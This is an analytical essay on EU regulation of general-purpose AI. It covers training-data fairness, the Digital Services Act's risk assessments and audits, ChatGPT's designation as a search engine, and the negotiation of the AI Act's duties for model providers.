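The most original duty the essay proposes concerns training data. The draft Act addressed whether the data was complete, accurate and free of bias, and Helberger and Diakopoulos want the law also to address how the developer obtained it. They use the term "extraction fairness" for concerns about the mass use of people's work without their knowledge, authorisation, acknowledgement or compensation. By their account, ChatGPT was trained on some 300 billion words, including news reports, literary texts and personal data.

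Responsibility for training data is the best example of a duty that has to rest on the developer. A novelist whose book was used to train a model has the same complaint whether a customer later uses the model for poems or for policing. Downstream companies cannot remedy that complaint, and a law that regulates only uses will not cover it.

Putting the idea into practice is harder, because the four parts of the definition lead to different rules. Knowledge requires disclosure, and authorisation requires a way to consent or refuse. Acknowledgement may be impossible when an answer draws on millions of texts. Compensation requires a price and someone to distribute the money. Helberger and Diakopoulos do not choose among these. Even disclosure is difficult, Hacker told the German parliament, because a developer that has processed 20 million images cannot have a lawyer decide which of them are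 protected by copyright. He suggests that developers disclose everything that *may* be protected and leave each author to make a claim.

The adopted Act addresses a small part of this. Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). An author may learn something from the summary, but neither duty entitles her to credit or payment.

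Whether it is fair to take people's material for training does not depend on the model being general, though. A developer could scrape a million portraits without permission to train a model that only recognises faces. The concern supports a rule for all models trained on other people's material at scale, and general-purpose models would be the largest group it covers.

### Private rules

If the law does not define what a system is for, the provider will define it by contract, which Helberger and Diakopoulos call private ordering. OpenAI decided for itself which uses carried greater risk, and its list went beyond the Act's. The provider of Stable Diffusion banned many uses that the Act allowed, including defamation, harassment and medical advice.

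The authors regard such contract terms as useful, but they argue that the provider knows more than the customer about what the system can do, usually has more bargaining power, and has a reason to shift liability to the customer. They therefore recommend that regulators check whether the terms and instructions are fair and adequate.

Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023), a response from an organisation interested in open-source AI, is more optimistic about private rules. It suggests that RAIL licences, under which a developer publishes a model openly but forbids certain uses, could work alongside regulation. Such licences can cover new risks faster than legislation can. But enforcement depends on the developer finding out about a breach and being willing to act on it, and someone harmed by the misuse is not a party to the licence.

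Reviewing providers' terms is one of the more practical parts of the proposal, because regulators don't have to predict how a model will be used. For instance, a regulator could require a provider that forbids medical use to explain why and say what tests it has run. Private users already had some protection, because EU law lets courts strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts, but small businesses had less.

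### A definition that may date

A class defined by technology can go out of date. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that the Act's treatment of general-purpose models already shows signs of this. The Act assumes a chain from model to system to deployer, but many products now combine several models, and developers train new models on the output of older ones. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, do not fit neatly into either the high-risk or the general-purpose class. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, but the examples are easy to verify.

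The vocabulary has been just as unstable, including the EU's definition of AI. According to Boine and Rolnick, the 2018 definition covered systems that take actions "with some degree of autonomy", the 2021 definition covered software made with listed techniques, and the definition then moved back towards autonomy.

Definitions based on purpose also become outdated. The Commission set out its purpose-based approach in a white paper in February 2020, and that June OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose. The draft of April 2021 still kept the approach. Helberger and Diakopoulos add that the list of high-risk uses is difficult to amend. They could answer the objection that their category ties the law to one technology by defining it as systems without a fixed use. This would cover agents too, but it would make the category very wide.

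### Liability instead

Another proposal, in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023), would drop most risk classes and replace the high-risk rules with liability for unlawful results. Developers and deployers of continuously updated systems would share a duty to correct such results quickly, and developers could not pass that duty to their customers by contract.

Who is liable would depend on how a system is deployed and where a problem with its data comes from:

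| Source of the data problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as a change in the world or a privacy rule that withholds data | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour, such as an attack or an attempt to game the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

The proposal's example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. The developer has to supply an update if the country changes its plates, but the operator is responsible if a driver gets in with a fake plate. A chatbot keeps learning from new data, so both its developer and the company offering it should be liable if someone feeds it biased material. For open-source models, liability would fall first on whoever adapts the model to a particular use.

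This approach has advantages over a new category. Nobody has to define general-purpose AI or predict its uses, and joint liability gives both companies a reason to cooperate. It would also address the radio host's complaint better than a risk assessment would, because he knows he has been harmed and which system harmed him.

It works less well for harm that breaks no law or that nobody notices. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same slanted account of an election may leave no one with a claim. The scheme also concentrates on data. Boine and Rolnick list eight harms from general-purpose systems, and even very strict data rules might prevent only one of them, bias. Victims would also need help proving their claims. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have given them access to evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the provider's fault had caused the harm, but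 it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Liability would not remove the need for rules on developers either. Kretschmer and colleagues would let a developer escape liability only if it had disclosed enough about its inputs. A standard set in advance would save each court from having to decide how much disclosure is enough.

### Three test cases

A **frontier chatbot**, meaning one built on a model among the most capable available, fits the proposal best. It has a very wide range of uses and many millions of users. Its provider writes the terms and trained the model on other people's work. It is unclear which duties would apply when the chatbot is put to a high-risk use, such as when an emergency service uses it to decide which callers get an ambulance first. If general-risk duties replaced the high-risk ones, the new category would weaken protection where people need it most. The general-risk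 duties would have to apply in addition to the high-risk ones, as the transparency duties for chatbots do.

A small open model can be general-purpose without having the scale of the largest models. Suppose a university group publishes a language model that anyone can download and change. The group cannot see how people use it or recall the copies, so a duty to monitor its effects would be pointless. It would be reasonable to require the group to document the training data and known faults, since only the group has that information. In practice the EU has been more lenient. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that the documentation commitments in the voluntary code for model providers do not cover free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

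However, small models are not necessarily safe. Hacker had warned in May 2023 about the burden on open-source developers, but that December he called for a ban on the fully open release of models above a certain level of performance. He was responding to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, and worried that users could remove its safeguards. One threshold he suggested was the performance of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Mixtral had already matched or passed GPT-3.5 on many tests, so the ban would have come too late to prevent its release.

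A **widely used speech-recognition model** operates at scale but is less general. It only turns speech into text, though it may do so in phones, call centres, hospitals and asylum interviews. Hacker, Engel and Mauer objected that the Council's definition, which included speech recognition, covered even simple systems with a narrow range of abilities.

By the essay's reasoning, a speech-recognition model could belong in the general-risk category. It has no fixed context of use, and if it makes errors with a certain accent, those errors will spread to every product that relies on it. But its developer needs to run only a limited number of tests. The developer can measure how many words the model gets wrong for each language, accent and age group, and publish the results. A hospital or an asylum office can then judge whether the error rate is acceptable for its purposes. For such a model, a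 duty to test and disclose would deal with most of the problem without a new risk category. The case for a separate category is stronger for models that perform many different tasks than for those that perform one task in many places.

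## What would a duty to monitor systemic risks involve?

The general-risk category was meant to cover all general-purpose AI, but Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a further duty for the largest models only. Providers of "very large generative AI models" would have to look regularly for systemic risks and reduce the ones they find. A university group that publishes a small language model would belong to the category but not have this duty. They modelled the duty on Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess how their services may harm society.

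The duty was proposed because nobody could predict how these models would affect society. When the essay appeared, Parliament was concentrating on AI-generated text that readers might mistake for human writing. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought the greater harm might come from elsewhere, such as people relying on ChatGPT for legal advice, so they preferred recurring checks to a longer list of high-risk uses.

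The essay does not define "very large", which could refer to the size of the model or its number of users. The DSA counts users, so copying its threshold would leave out a very capable model with few users. The AI Act later adopted a different measure, the computing power used in training.

### Two meanings of "general monitoring"

The essay's conclusion calls the duty a "general monitoring obligation for systemic risks". This wording is unfortunate because "general monitoring" in EU internet law means checking everything that users send or store for illegal content. Article 8 of the DSA forbids authorities to impose such a duty on intermediary services, which include web hosts, social networks and search engines.

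The essay is about a provider studying the effects of its own system. For example, the provider of a chatbot might check whether the chatbot describes one party's programme less accurately than another's. It can do this by asking the model the same questions thousands of times, without reading any user's conversations.

The two meanings could conflict where the harm arises in the conversations themselves. A provider that wants to know how often people use its chatbot to write threats, or whether teenagers are becoming dependent on it, needs information about real use. Usage statistics, such as the length and time of sessions, are the least intrusive option but reveal little about content. A random sample of conversations, with names removed, would give a fair estimate of how common a problem is. Scanning every conversation would give the most complete answer, but a law that required it would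 come very close to what Article 8 prohibits. Article 8 restricts authorities, not companies, so a provider could still choose to scan everything within the limits of data protection law. A vague monitoring duty with large fines might well encourage this, so the law should state that samples are enough.

Another option is to test systems with simulated users, as *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) proposes for social media. In its example, researchers create one set of fake accounts for 14- to 17-year-olds and another for 18- to 25-year-olds, with the same interests. The accounts use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the researchers compare how many personalised advertisements each group sees. The same design would work for a chatbot, but the paper acknowledges that such tests are technically demanding, artificial and hard to replicate. They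 could show how a chatbot treats a simulated 15-year-old, but not how many real 15-year-olds have the same experience.

### The DSA's yearly cycle

The DSA surrounds the risk assessment with several other duties. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, set out most of them article by article:

1. **Designation.** The duties apply to services with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. The provider counts its own users. After designation it has four months to comply.
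2. **Risk assessment.** Under Article 34, the provider assesses its systemic risks every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The law names four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence or harm to public health, minors and well-being. The provider has to consider how its algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices contribute.
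3. **Mitigation.** Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. One example, from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, is software that detects emojis used as code for selling drugs.
4. **Audit.** Under Article 37, an independent firm checks the provider's compliance every year. The provider selects and pays the firm, and must respond in writing to any faults it finds.
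5. **Researcher access.** Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data for the study of systemic risks. Other researchers can ask for data that is already publicly accessible on the service.
6. **Publication.** Under Article 42, the provider publishes the assessment, the audit report and its response, without confidential details.

Suppose a chatbot gives voters a slanted account of an election. Under a duty to monitor systemic risks, its provider would have to look for the slant before anyone complained, correct it, and show an auditor how it had tested the correction. A university could then ask for data and repeat the test.

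### What the platforms' assessments contain

Many platforms have now been through three rounds of assessment, and the evidence of how the duty works in practice is fairly discouraging.

The platforms largely decide for themselves how to measure risk. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of eight social networks, notes that regulators had issued no guidance on method, so each company chose its own. Only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, used the same one. Sekwenz and colleagues found large differences among 19 early reports. Snapchat checks a random sample of posts every day and gives a 5 per cent margin of error. YouTube estimates how many rule-breaking videos its systems miss, but does not give its sample size. Meta mentions "continuous testing" but gives few other details. Even Snapchat's figure measures only how much content breaks the rules, which is easier to measure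 than whether a service harms public debate.

Later rounds did not improve much. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil-society groups Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), examines how seven services assessed risks to elections and public debate in their November 2025 reports. It scores the reports on four benchmarks, using a five-step scale from "very weak" to "very strong". The services of Meta, Google and LinkedIn never scored above "limited", the middle step. Most of the reports attributed the risks to bad actors, such as foreign disinformation campaigns, and included little about the platforms' own ranking algorithms. They listed many countermeasures but gave no baseline figures, so outsiders could not tell whether any had worked.

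The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law compared all three rounds of risk assessments from five platforms, with a focus on fundamental rights. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it reported some progress but also vague statements of risk, irrelevant or missing data, and little attention to differences between EU countries. Many of the platforms' reports were more than 100 pages long.

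These are campaign groups that judged the reports by standards they chose themselves. They saw only the published versions, while the Commission can demand more. But a missing baseline figure is easy to verify, and two groups with different methods found the same gap.

Part of the problem is that the DSA lists kinds of systemic risk but does not define the term. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reviews the criticism of this omission. An open list leaves room for political pressure and for negotiation with the platforms. Experts from different disciplines can also reach incompatible conclusions about the same service, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between them. In the case of the slanted chatbot, a computer scientist might count factual errors while a political scientist measured changes in voters'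 opinions, and they could disagree about whether there was a systemic risk.

However, the open list also makes the duty useful for a new technology. The better remedy is to keep the list open and standardise the measurements, for instance by requiring every provider to publish its sample size and a figure from the previous year. The regulators have not gone that far. In their first joint overview of systemic risks, they expressly avoided setting benchmarks, according to Liberties and EPD. Watolla (2026), in *A critical examination of the European Board's first report*, calls the overview largely a descriptive compilation.

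Standard forms will not solve everything either. The Commission has already harmonised the platforms' transparency reports on content moderation, which are a different set of documents. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) evaluated the data from the eight largest social media platforms after that change and found that compliance and quality still varied.

### The auditors

An outside audit should make up for the weaknesses of self-assessment. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audits from the first round. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked whether the paperwork existed and was consistent, and most of their verdicts were positive. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative one.

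Auditors gave no verdict on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Commission was already investigating all four, and an industry group of auditors had advised its members to withhold their opinion in many such cases, arguing that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. So an audit opinion may be missing for the services where there is most reason to want one.

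X's auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow that advice. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation. For the next round it hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Albert sees this as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor. One case doesn't establish a pattern, and 17 of the 19 companies kept their auditors, but nothing in the DSA prevents other companies from replacing an auditor for the same reason.

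The audits of simpler duties are not much more convincing. Solarova and colleagues compared four audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty they examined bans platforms from showing profile-based advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Meta's auditor accepted whatever age users had stated. YouTube's auditor wrote that the platform sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy but published no figures. Both auditors gave passing results. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not get enough evidence about changes to the recommendation system over the whole period, and gave TikTok a worse result. The confidential versions may contain better evidence, but in the public ones, platforms seem to get better results when their auditors are vague.

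Small samples are another weakness. Sekwenz and colleagues quote EY's rule of testing 25 cases when there are more than 250. If a safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time, a random sample of 25 will contain no failures in about 28 per cent of audits. That risk of missing a problem may be acceptable for invoices, but on a service with tens of millions of users, a 5 per cent failure rate affects many people.

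These problems would probably be worse for AI models than for platforms. A platform audit checks a system at one point in time, but the system's algorithms keep changing. A provider that updates its chatbot every few weeks could replace the audited version before the audit report comes out.

Independent researchers could in principle fill the gap. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch is using its right to internal data to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute described considerable obstacles to access while the rules on internal data were still a draft, and EDRi's article adds that X has restricted access and that many organisations lack the skills to analyse the data.

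### Fines and changes in conduct

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and did not properly examine how recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal products. The Commission had an independent organisation buy goods on the site and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child.

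The monitoring duty was enforceable in the Temu case because Temu had underestimated a risk that a laboratory could measure against existing safety standards. No equivalent test exists for harm to public debate. The Commission's other early fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency duties, and its investigation of X's systemic-risk duties was still open then. X has appealed, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. The Temu case took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine, which is a long time in the life of an AI model.

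There is less evidence that the assessments have changed what platforms do. The clearest example is TikTok Lite Rewards, a programme that gave users points for watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain without the advance assessment that Article 34 requires, and withdrew it from the EU after the Commission opened proceedings. Retail Insight Network's *EC fines China's Temu €200m* reports that Temu says it has strengthened its risk assessment since the investigation, though it considers the fine disproportionate. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* reports that the Commission also reached a preliminary finding against TikTok under the DSA in February 2026, over addictive design.

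In these cases, the regulator applied the pressure. There is much less evidence of improvement where platforms were responding only to their own assessment or an auditor's advice, as X was with FTI's recommendations. None of the studies above measured whether users experienced less harm after an assessment than before it. The assessments may have led to improvements that companies did not publish, but outsiders cannot tell from the reports.

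The DSA's record therefore supports a monitoring duty under which a regulator can test providers' own reports and punish providers for inaccurate ones, because reporting alone would achieve little.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

ChatGPT will be the first chatbot to go through this cycle. The DSA covers services that host or find other people's content, and ChatGPT mostly produces its own, so it was not obvious that the DSA applied to it. But ChatGPT has also been able to search the web since October 2024, and OpenAI has to publish how many people in the EU use that function. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported the early figures, and Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* reported the autumn 2025 figure. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the latest figure.

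| Date or period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | about 120 million |
| At designation, August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large online search engines. The duties that come with this designation will apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

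This is slow for a technology that grows so fast. ChatGPT search was just below the threshold in March 2025 and had nearly three times the required number of users by that autumn, but the duties will start more than a year after that. The public will wait even longer for the results. The first platforms' duties began in August 2023, and their reports came out in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in spring 2028.

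It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. On the narrow reading in The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses with it whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, fears that its strictest duties will not cover emotional dependency and manipulative design.

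Vermeulen and Lemoine interpret Article 34 more broadly. It covers risks from a service "and its related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be such a system. Even if it isn't, the model's training and design affect which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them, so OpenAI could not assess the search function without examining the model. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) concludes that ChatGPT resembles both a search engine and a platform and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both.

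The Commission's explanation could support either reading. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, "including by searching the web". "Including" suggests that web search is only one of the ways ChatGPT answers. But the designation is based on user numbers that include only people who use search.

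The broader reading fits the law's purpose better. A voter who gets a false answer about an election is misled in the same way whether ChatGPT took it from a website or made it up, and may not know which happened. But this reading would require the Commission to stretch a law not written for chatbots, and OpenAI could challenge that in court.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform instead of a search engine. Platforms have some protection from liability for content that their users upload. The Next Web points out that the platform label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers are other people's content and that OpenAI merely hosts them. The search-engine label avoids that implication, but it is unclear whether it covers the chat function.

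### Where the two laws overlap

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Recital 118 of the Act is meant to avoid duplicate work. If a model is part of a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to it. The corresponding AI Act duties then "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

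The presumption will save OpenAI less work than it seems to. It appears only in a non-binding recital, and no article of the Act repeats it. It cannot sensibly apply to ChatGPT before January 2027, when the DSA duties begin. The recital also does not specify whether a search engine that rents its model from another developer would, by doing its own assessment, release that developer from its duties.

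More importantly, the two laws focus on different dangers. According to The Next Web, the main risks in the AI Act's guidance are nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Only manipulation clearly overlaps with the DSA's list, which includes risks to elections and public debate. A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen would probably fall under the recital's exception, so the AI Act's duties would still apply. Teenagers' dependency on chatbots is closer to the DSA's list, which includes minors and mental well-being, but the DSA's duties may not cover the chat function, and the AI Act's guidance has other priorities. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights.

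Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but they argue that less advanced models can also do widespread damage through manipulation or invented facts. They propose broader assessments and closer coordination between the two laws. The Commission could start doing this for ChatGPT without new legislation, because it supervises OpenAI under both laws. It could ask for one assessment, covering search, chat and the underlying model, to use under both.

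But the DSA cannot replace a duty on model providers, because it applies only to services. A developer can sell the same model to thousands of companies for hiring, lending or content moderation, and their products may all have far fewer than 45 million users. Hacker and colleagues describe how a systematic bias in a leading model would spread through all these sectors at once. The DSA would not require any of these companies to look for it.

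## Did the EU adopt a general-risk category?

The EU did not create a category with that name, but the AI Act does put duties on providers of general-purpose models, whom the DSA does not cover. A separate chapter sets basic duties for almost all of these providers and additional ones for those whose models pose systemic risk. Negotiators agreed on the chapter in December 2023, ten months after Helberger and Diakopoulos published their essay. In between, Parliament pressed for binding duties on every foundation model, while three of the largest member states wanted almost none. The outcome resembles the essay's proposal in outline but differs in most details.

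### Parliament's duties for every model

The Council settled its text within a week of ChatGPT's release. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) points out that Parliament's slower pace gave it the opportunity to consider the new models thoroughly. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Union's record of the procedure.

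Parliament's answer was a new Article 28b. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it applied to every foundation model regardless of size, including free and open-source ones. Before releasing a model, the provider would have had to:

- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remained;
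- check whether its data sources were suitable, look for bias and take measures against it;
- test the model for qualities such as performance, safety and cybersecurity;
- reduce and measure its energy use, once technical standards for this existed;
- write documentation that downstream providers could use to meet their own duties;
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

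Providers of generative AI also had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Article 28b came closer to a general-risk category than any other official text of 2023. It gave providers of foundation models their own duties, whatever customers later did with the models. But it had no lighter version for small providers, so a university group with a modest language model would have had to do the same risk assessment as OpenAI. It also focused on the period before release and on foreseeable risks, whereas Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted recurring checks for unforeseen ones.

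The Council and Parliament disagreed more about where to apply the rules than about their aim. A later Council note describes both as trying to share responsibility more fairly along the value chain. The Council's 2022 text applied the rules to systems that might serve a high-risk use, while Parliament applied them to the model, before anyone had built it into a system.

### Spain's three levels

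Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023 and had to find a text that both sides could accept. On 17 October it sent national governments a set of options with three levels of duties. All three levels involved red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, but providers of ordinary foundation models could do this testing themselves.

| Level | What would bring a provider into it | Main duties |
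|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Offering any such model | Evaluate the model, document it along with the results of internal red-teaming, inform downstream providers and let them test it |
| Very capable foundation models | Capabilities beyond the state of the art, with training compute as a sign of them | Also outside red-teaming, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and regular compliance checks |
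| General-purpose systems used at scale | 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | Outside red-teaming, and assessment and reduction of systemic risks |

The third level treated wide use as a source of risk in its own right. ChatGPT could have come under it because of its number of users, even if its underlying model had been unremarkable. The figures for the user threshold were provisional, and the presidency allowed for exceptions. A provider above the threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The duties could also extend to a system with fewer users if its risks could not be addressed at the model level.

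Both figures also appear in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on dominant online platforms, and the DSA also uses the 45 million figure. The DMA requires a company to reach both numbers, but Spain's option required only one, so it would have covered a model that thousands of firms use but few consumers have heard of.

The options also addressed the weakness in the Council's 2022 disclaimer, which required developers to act on misuse they knew about but not to look for it. Under the Spanish version, a provider that excluded high-risk uses had to introduce measures to detect and prevent them, while one that allowed such a use had to make its system meet the high-risk requirements for that use. A developer whose terms banned CV screening would therefore have had to look for customers like the firm that sells CV-screening software.

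A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce the rules for models and for systems used at scale. The presidency's reason was that these models are too complex for expertise to be spread over many authorities. It suggested funding the extra staff with levies on the largest providers, like those the DSA imposes on platforms, but the adopted AI Act contains no such levy.

Three levels would have duplicated some work. OpenAI might have had to assess systemic risks once for its model and again for ChatGPT, and the presidency admitted that the relation between the two needed more thought. But the law would also have covered ChatGPT's chat function directly, which the DSA may not do.

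### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the AI Act should regulate the application of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the application. They also opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal duties.

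Under the proposal, every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a short document that describes how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. Developers would base the cards on their own best practices, and a public body could help to write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them if developers broke the code of conduct after a certain time.

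Hacker, Engel and Mauer had made the same argument from use that year, but they still wanted some binding duties for all large generative models. The three governments drew a more radical conclusion from it. They also had an industrial interest, since France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies developing foundation models.

The objection about untested rules had some merit. Boine and Rolnick, who favoured strict rules, also objected to Article 28b's demand for predictable models. But their objection supports simpler duties, such as documentation, not making those duties unenforceable. A downstream provider gains little from a model card if nobody can penalise the developer for leaving out a known fault.

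France, Germany and Italy could put the whole law at risk. Under the Council's voting rules, four governments that represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a text. These three represent nearly half of the population, so they needed only one more country, of any size.

### The December agreement

On 28 November the Council of the EU's presidency presented a compromise that took account of governments' latest feedback. The presidency described the new duties for models as "very limited". Codes of practice now had a central role, but they supported binding duties instead of replacing them. A provider had to either follow an approved code or show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

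The third level was removed, but its threshold of 10,000 business users became a second test for models with systemic risk, alongside training compute. Meeting either test was enough. Wide use could therefore still put a provider in the upper level, although only business users counted.

Negotiators changed this once more before they reached agreement on 8 December. According to Kutterer, who draws on a compromise text of 7 December, the number of business users became one of several factors that the Commission may consider when it decides whether a model belongs in the upper level. The number of end users is another, with no figure attached. Less than two months earlier, scale of use had a level of its own. Training compute remained the automatic test, and negotiators lowered its threshold to a tenth of the November figure.

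The final law sets out the basic duties in Article 53. The provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
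- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The November draft required every provider to evaluate its model, but the final law requires this only for models with systemic risk.

The Act partly exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk. In November the presidency had asked governments whether they would accept an exemption for these models. Providers do not need to supply the two kinds of documentation if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free licence, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. This division makes sense because anyone can examine and test a published model, but publishing it reveals little about its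 training data.

Parliament therefore won binding duties for models, enforced by a central office. The three governments won a short list of duties for ordinary models and a large role for codes that industry helps to write. They did not win self-regulation, because the duties also apply to providers that sign no code, and the Commission can fine those providers. According to the EU's 2026 amending law, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption that a provider complies.

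### The proposal and the law compared

The similarity between the essay and the Act is not evidence that one led to the other. Kutterer traces the December agreement to Parliament's position, the structure of the Council's text, the Spanish and Commission proposals, the DSA and the DMA. Gstrein and colleagues cite the essay to describe how ChatGPT surprised lawmakers, not to claim that the essay shaped the law. The DSA was only a few months old when negotiations over models began, and was an obvious source for anyone in Brussels looking for a way to deal with systemic risk.

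| Point | Helberger and Diakopoulos, February 2023 | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate class | One category for all general-purpose AI | A chapter for general-purpose models | Adopted in another form |
| Trigger for monitoring | "Very large" generative models | Capability, with reach as a secondary factor | Changed |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose systems and models | Providers of models | Narrowed |
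| Data fairness | Knowledge, authorisation, acknowledgement, compensation | Copyright policy and training summary | Mostly dropped |
| Monitoring | Regular checks for harm to people and society | Assessment of risks specific to the most capable models | Adopted, but narrower |
| Contract terms | Regulators check that terms are fair and adequate | Written agreements with suppliers of high-risk systems | Mostly dropped |

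The law comes closest to the essay in giving general-purpose models a separate class. Kutterer calls systemic risk a new risk category beside the bans, the high-risk class and the transparency duties. The lower level of duties is a better match for "general risk", however, because it applies to a model whatever risk it poses. These duties add to the high-risk rules for systems, so an emergency service that uses a general-purpose model to rank callers is still subject to those rules.

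The lower level does less to stop faults at the source than Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted. Article 28b would have required providers to take measures against bias, while Article 53 requires them to document, where applicable, how they looked for it. A provider can meet that duty with an honest record even if its model is biased. The record helps a downstream provider that reads it and can choose another supplier, but the model stays biased for everyone else.

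The essay's examples of general-purpose AI, ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, are products, but the Act's chapter covers the models inside them. A company that rents a model and sells a general chatbot under its own name normally has no duties under that chapter, however many people use the chatbot. The chapter also excludes speech-recognition models, because they do a single task rather than a wide range of distinct ones. That exclusion is reasonable, but leaving out the chatbot is harder to defend, because its seller writes the instructions that shape its answers and can see how people use it.

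The trigger for monitoring changed for a related reason. Much of the essay's case rested on how quickly people had adopted ChatGPT. Under the Act, a model that half of Europe's schools depend on does not enter the upper level automatically if its training compute is below the threshold. The Commission can still put it there, and may consider the number of users, but nobody has to assess the model's effects on society until it does.

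The Act's monitoring duty, like the DSA's, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not include the DSA's yearly independent audit, researchers' access to data or publication of each assessment. The options Spain gave negotiators in October had included outside testers and independent auditors. The Act also limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, whereas the essay proposed that providers look for any harm to individuals or society.

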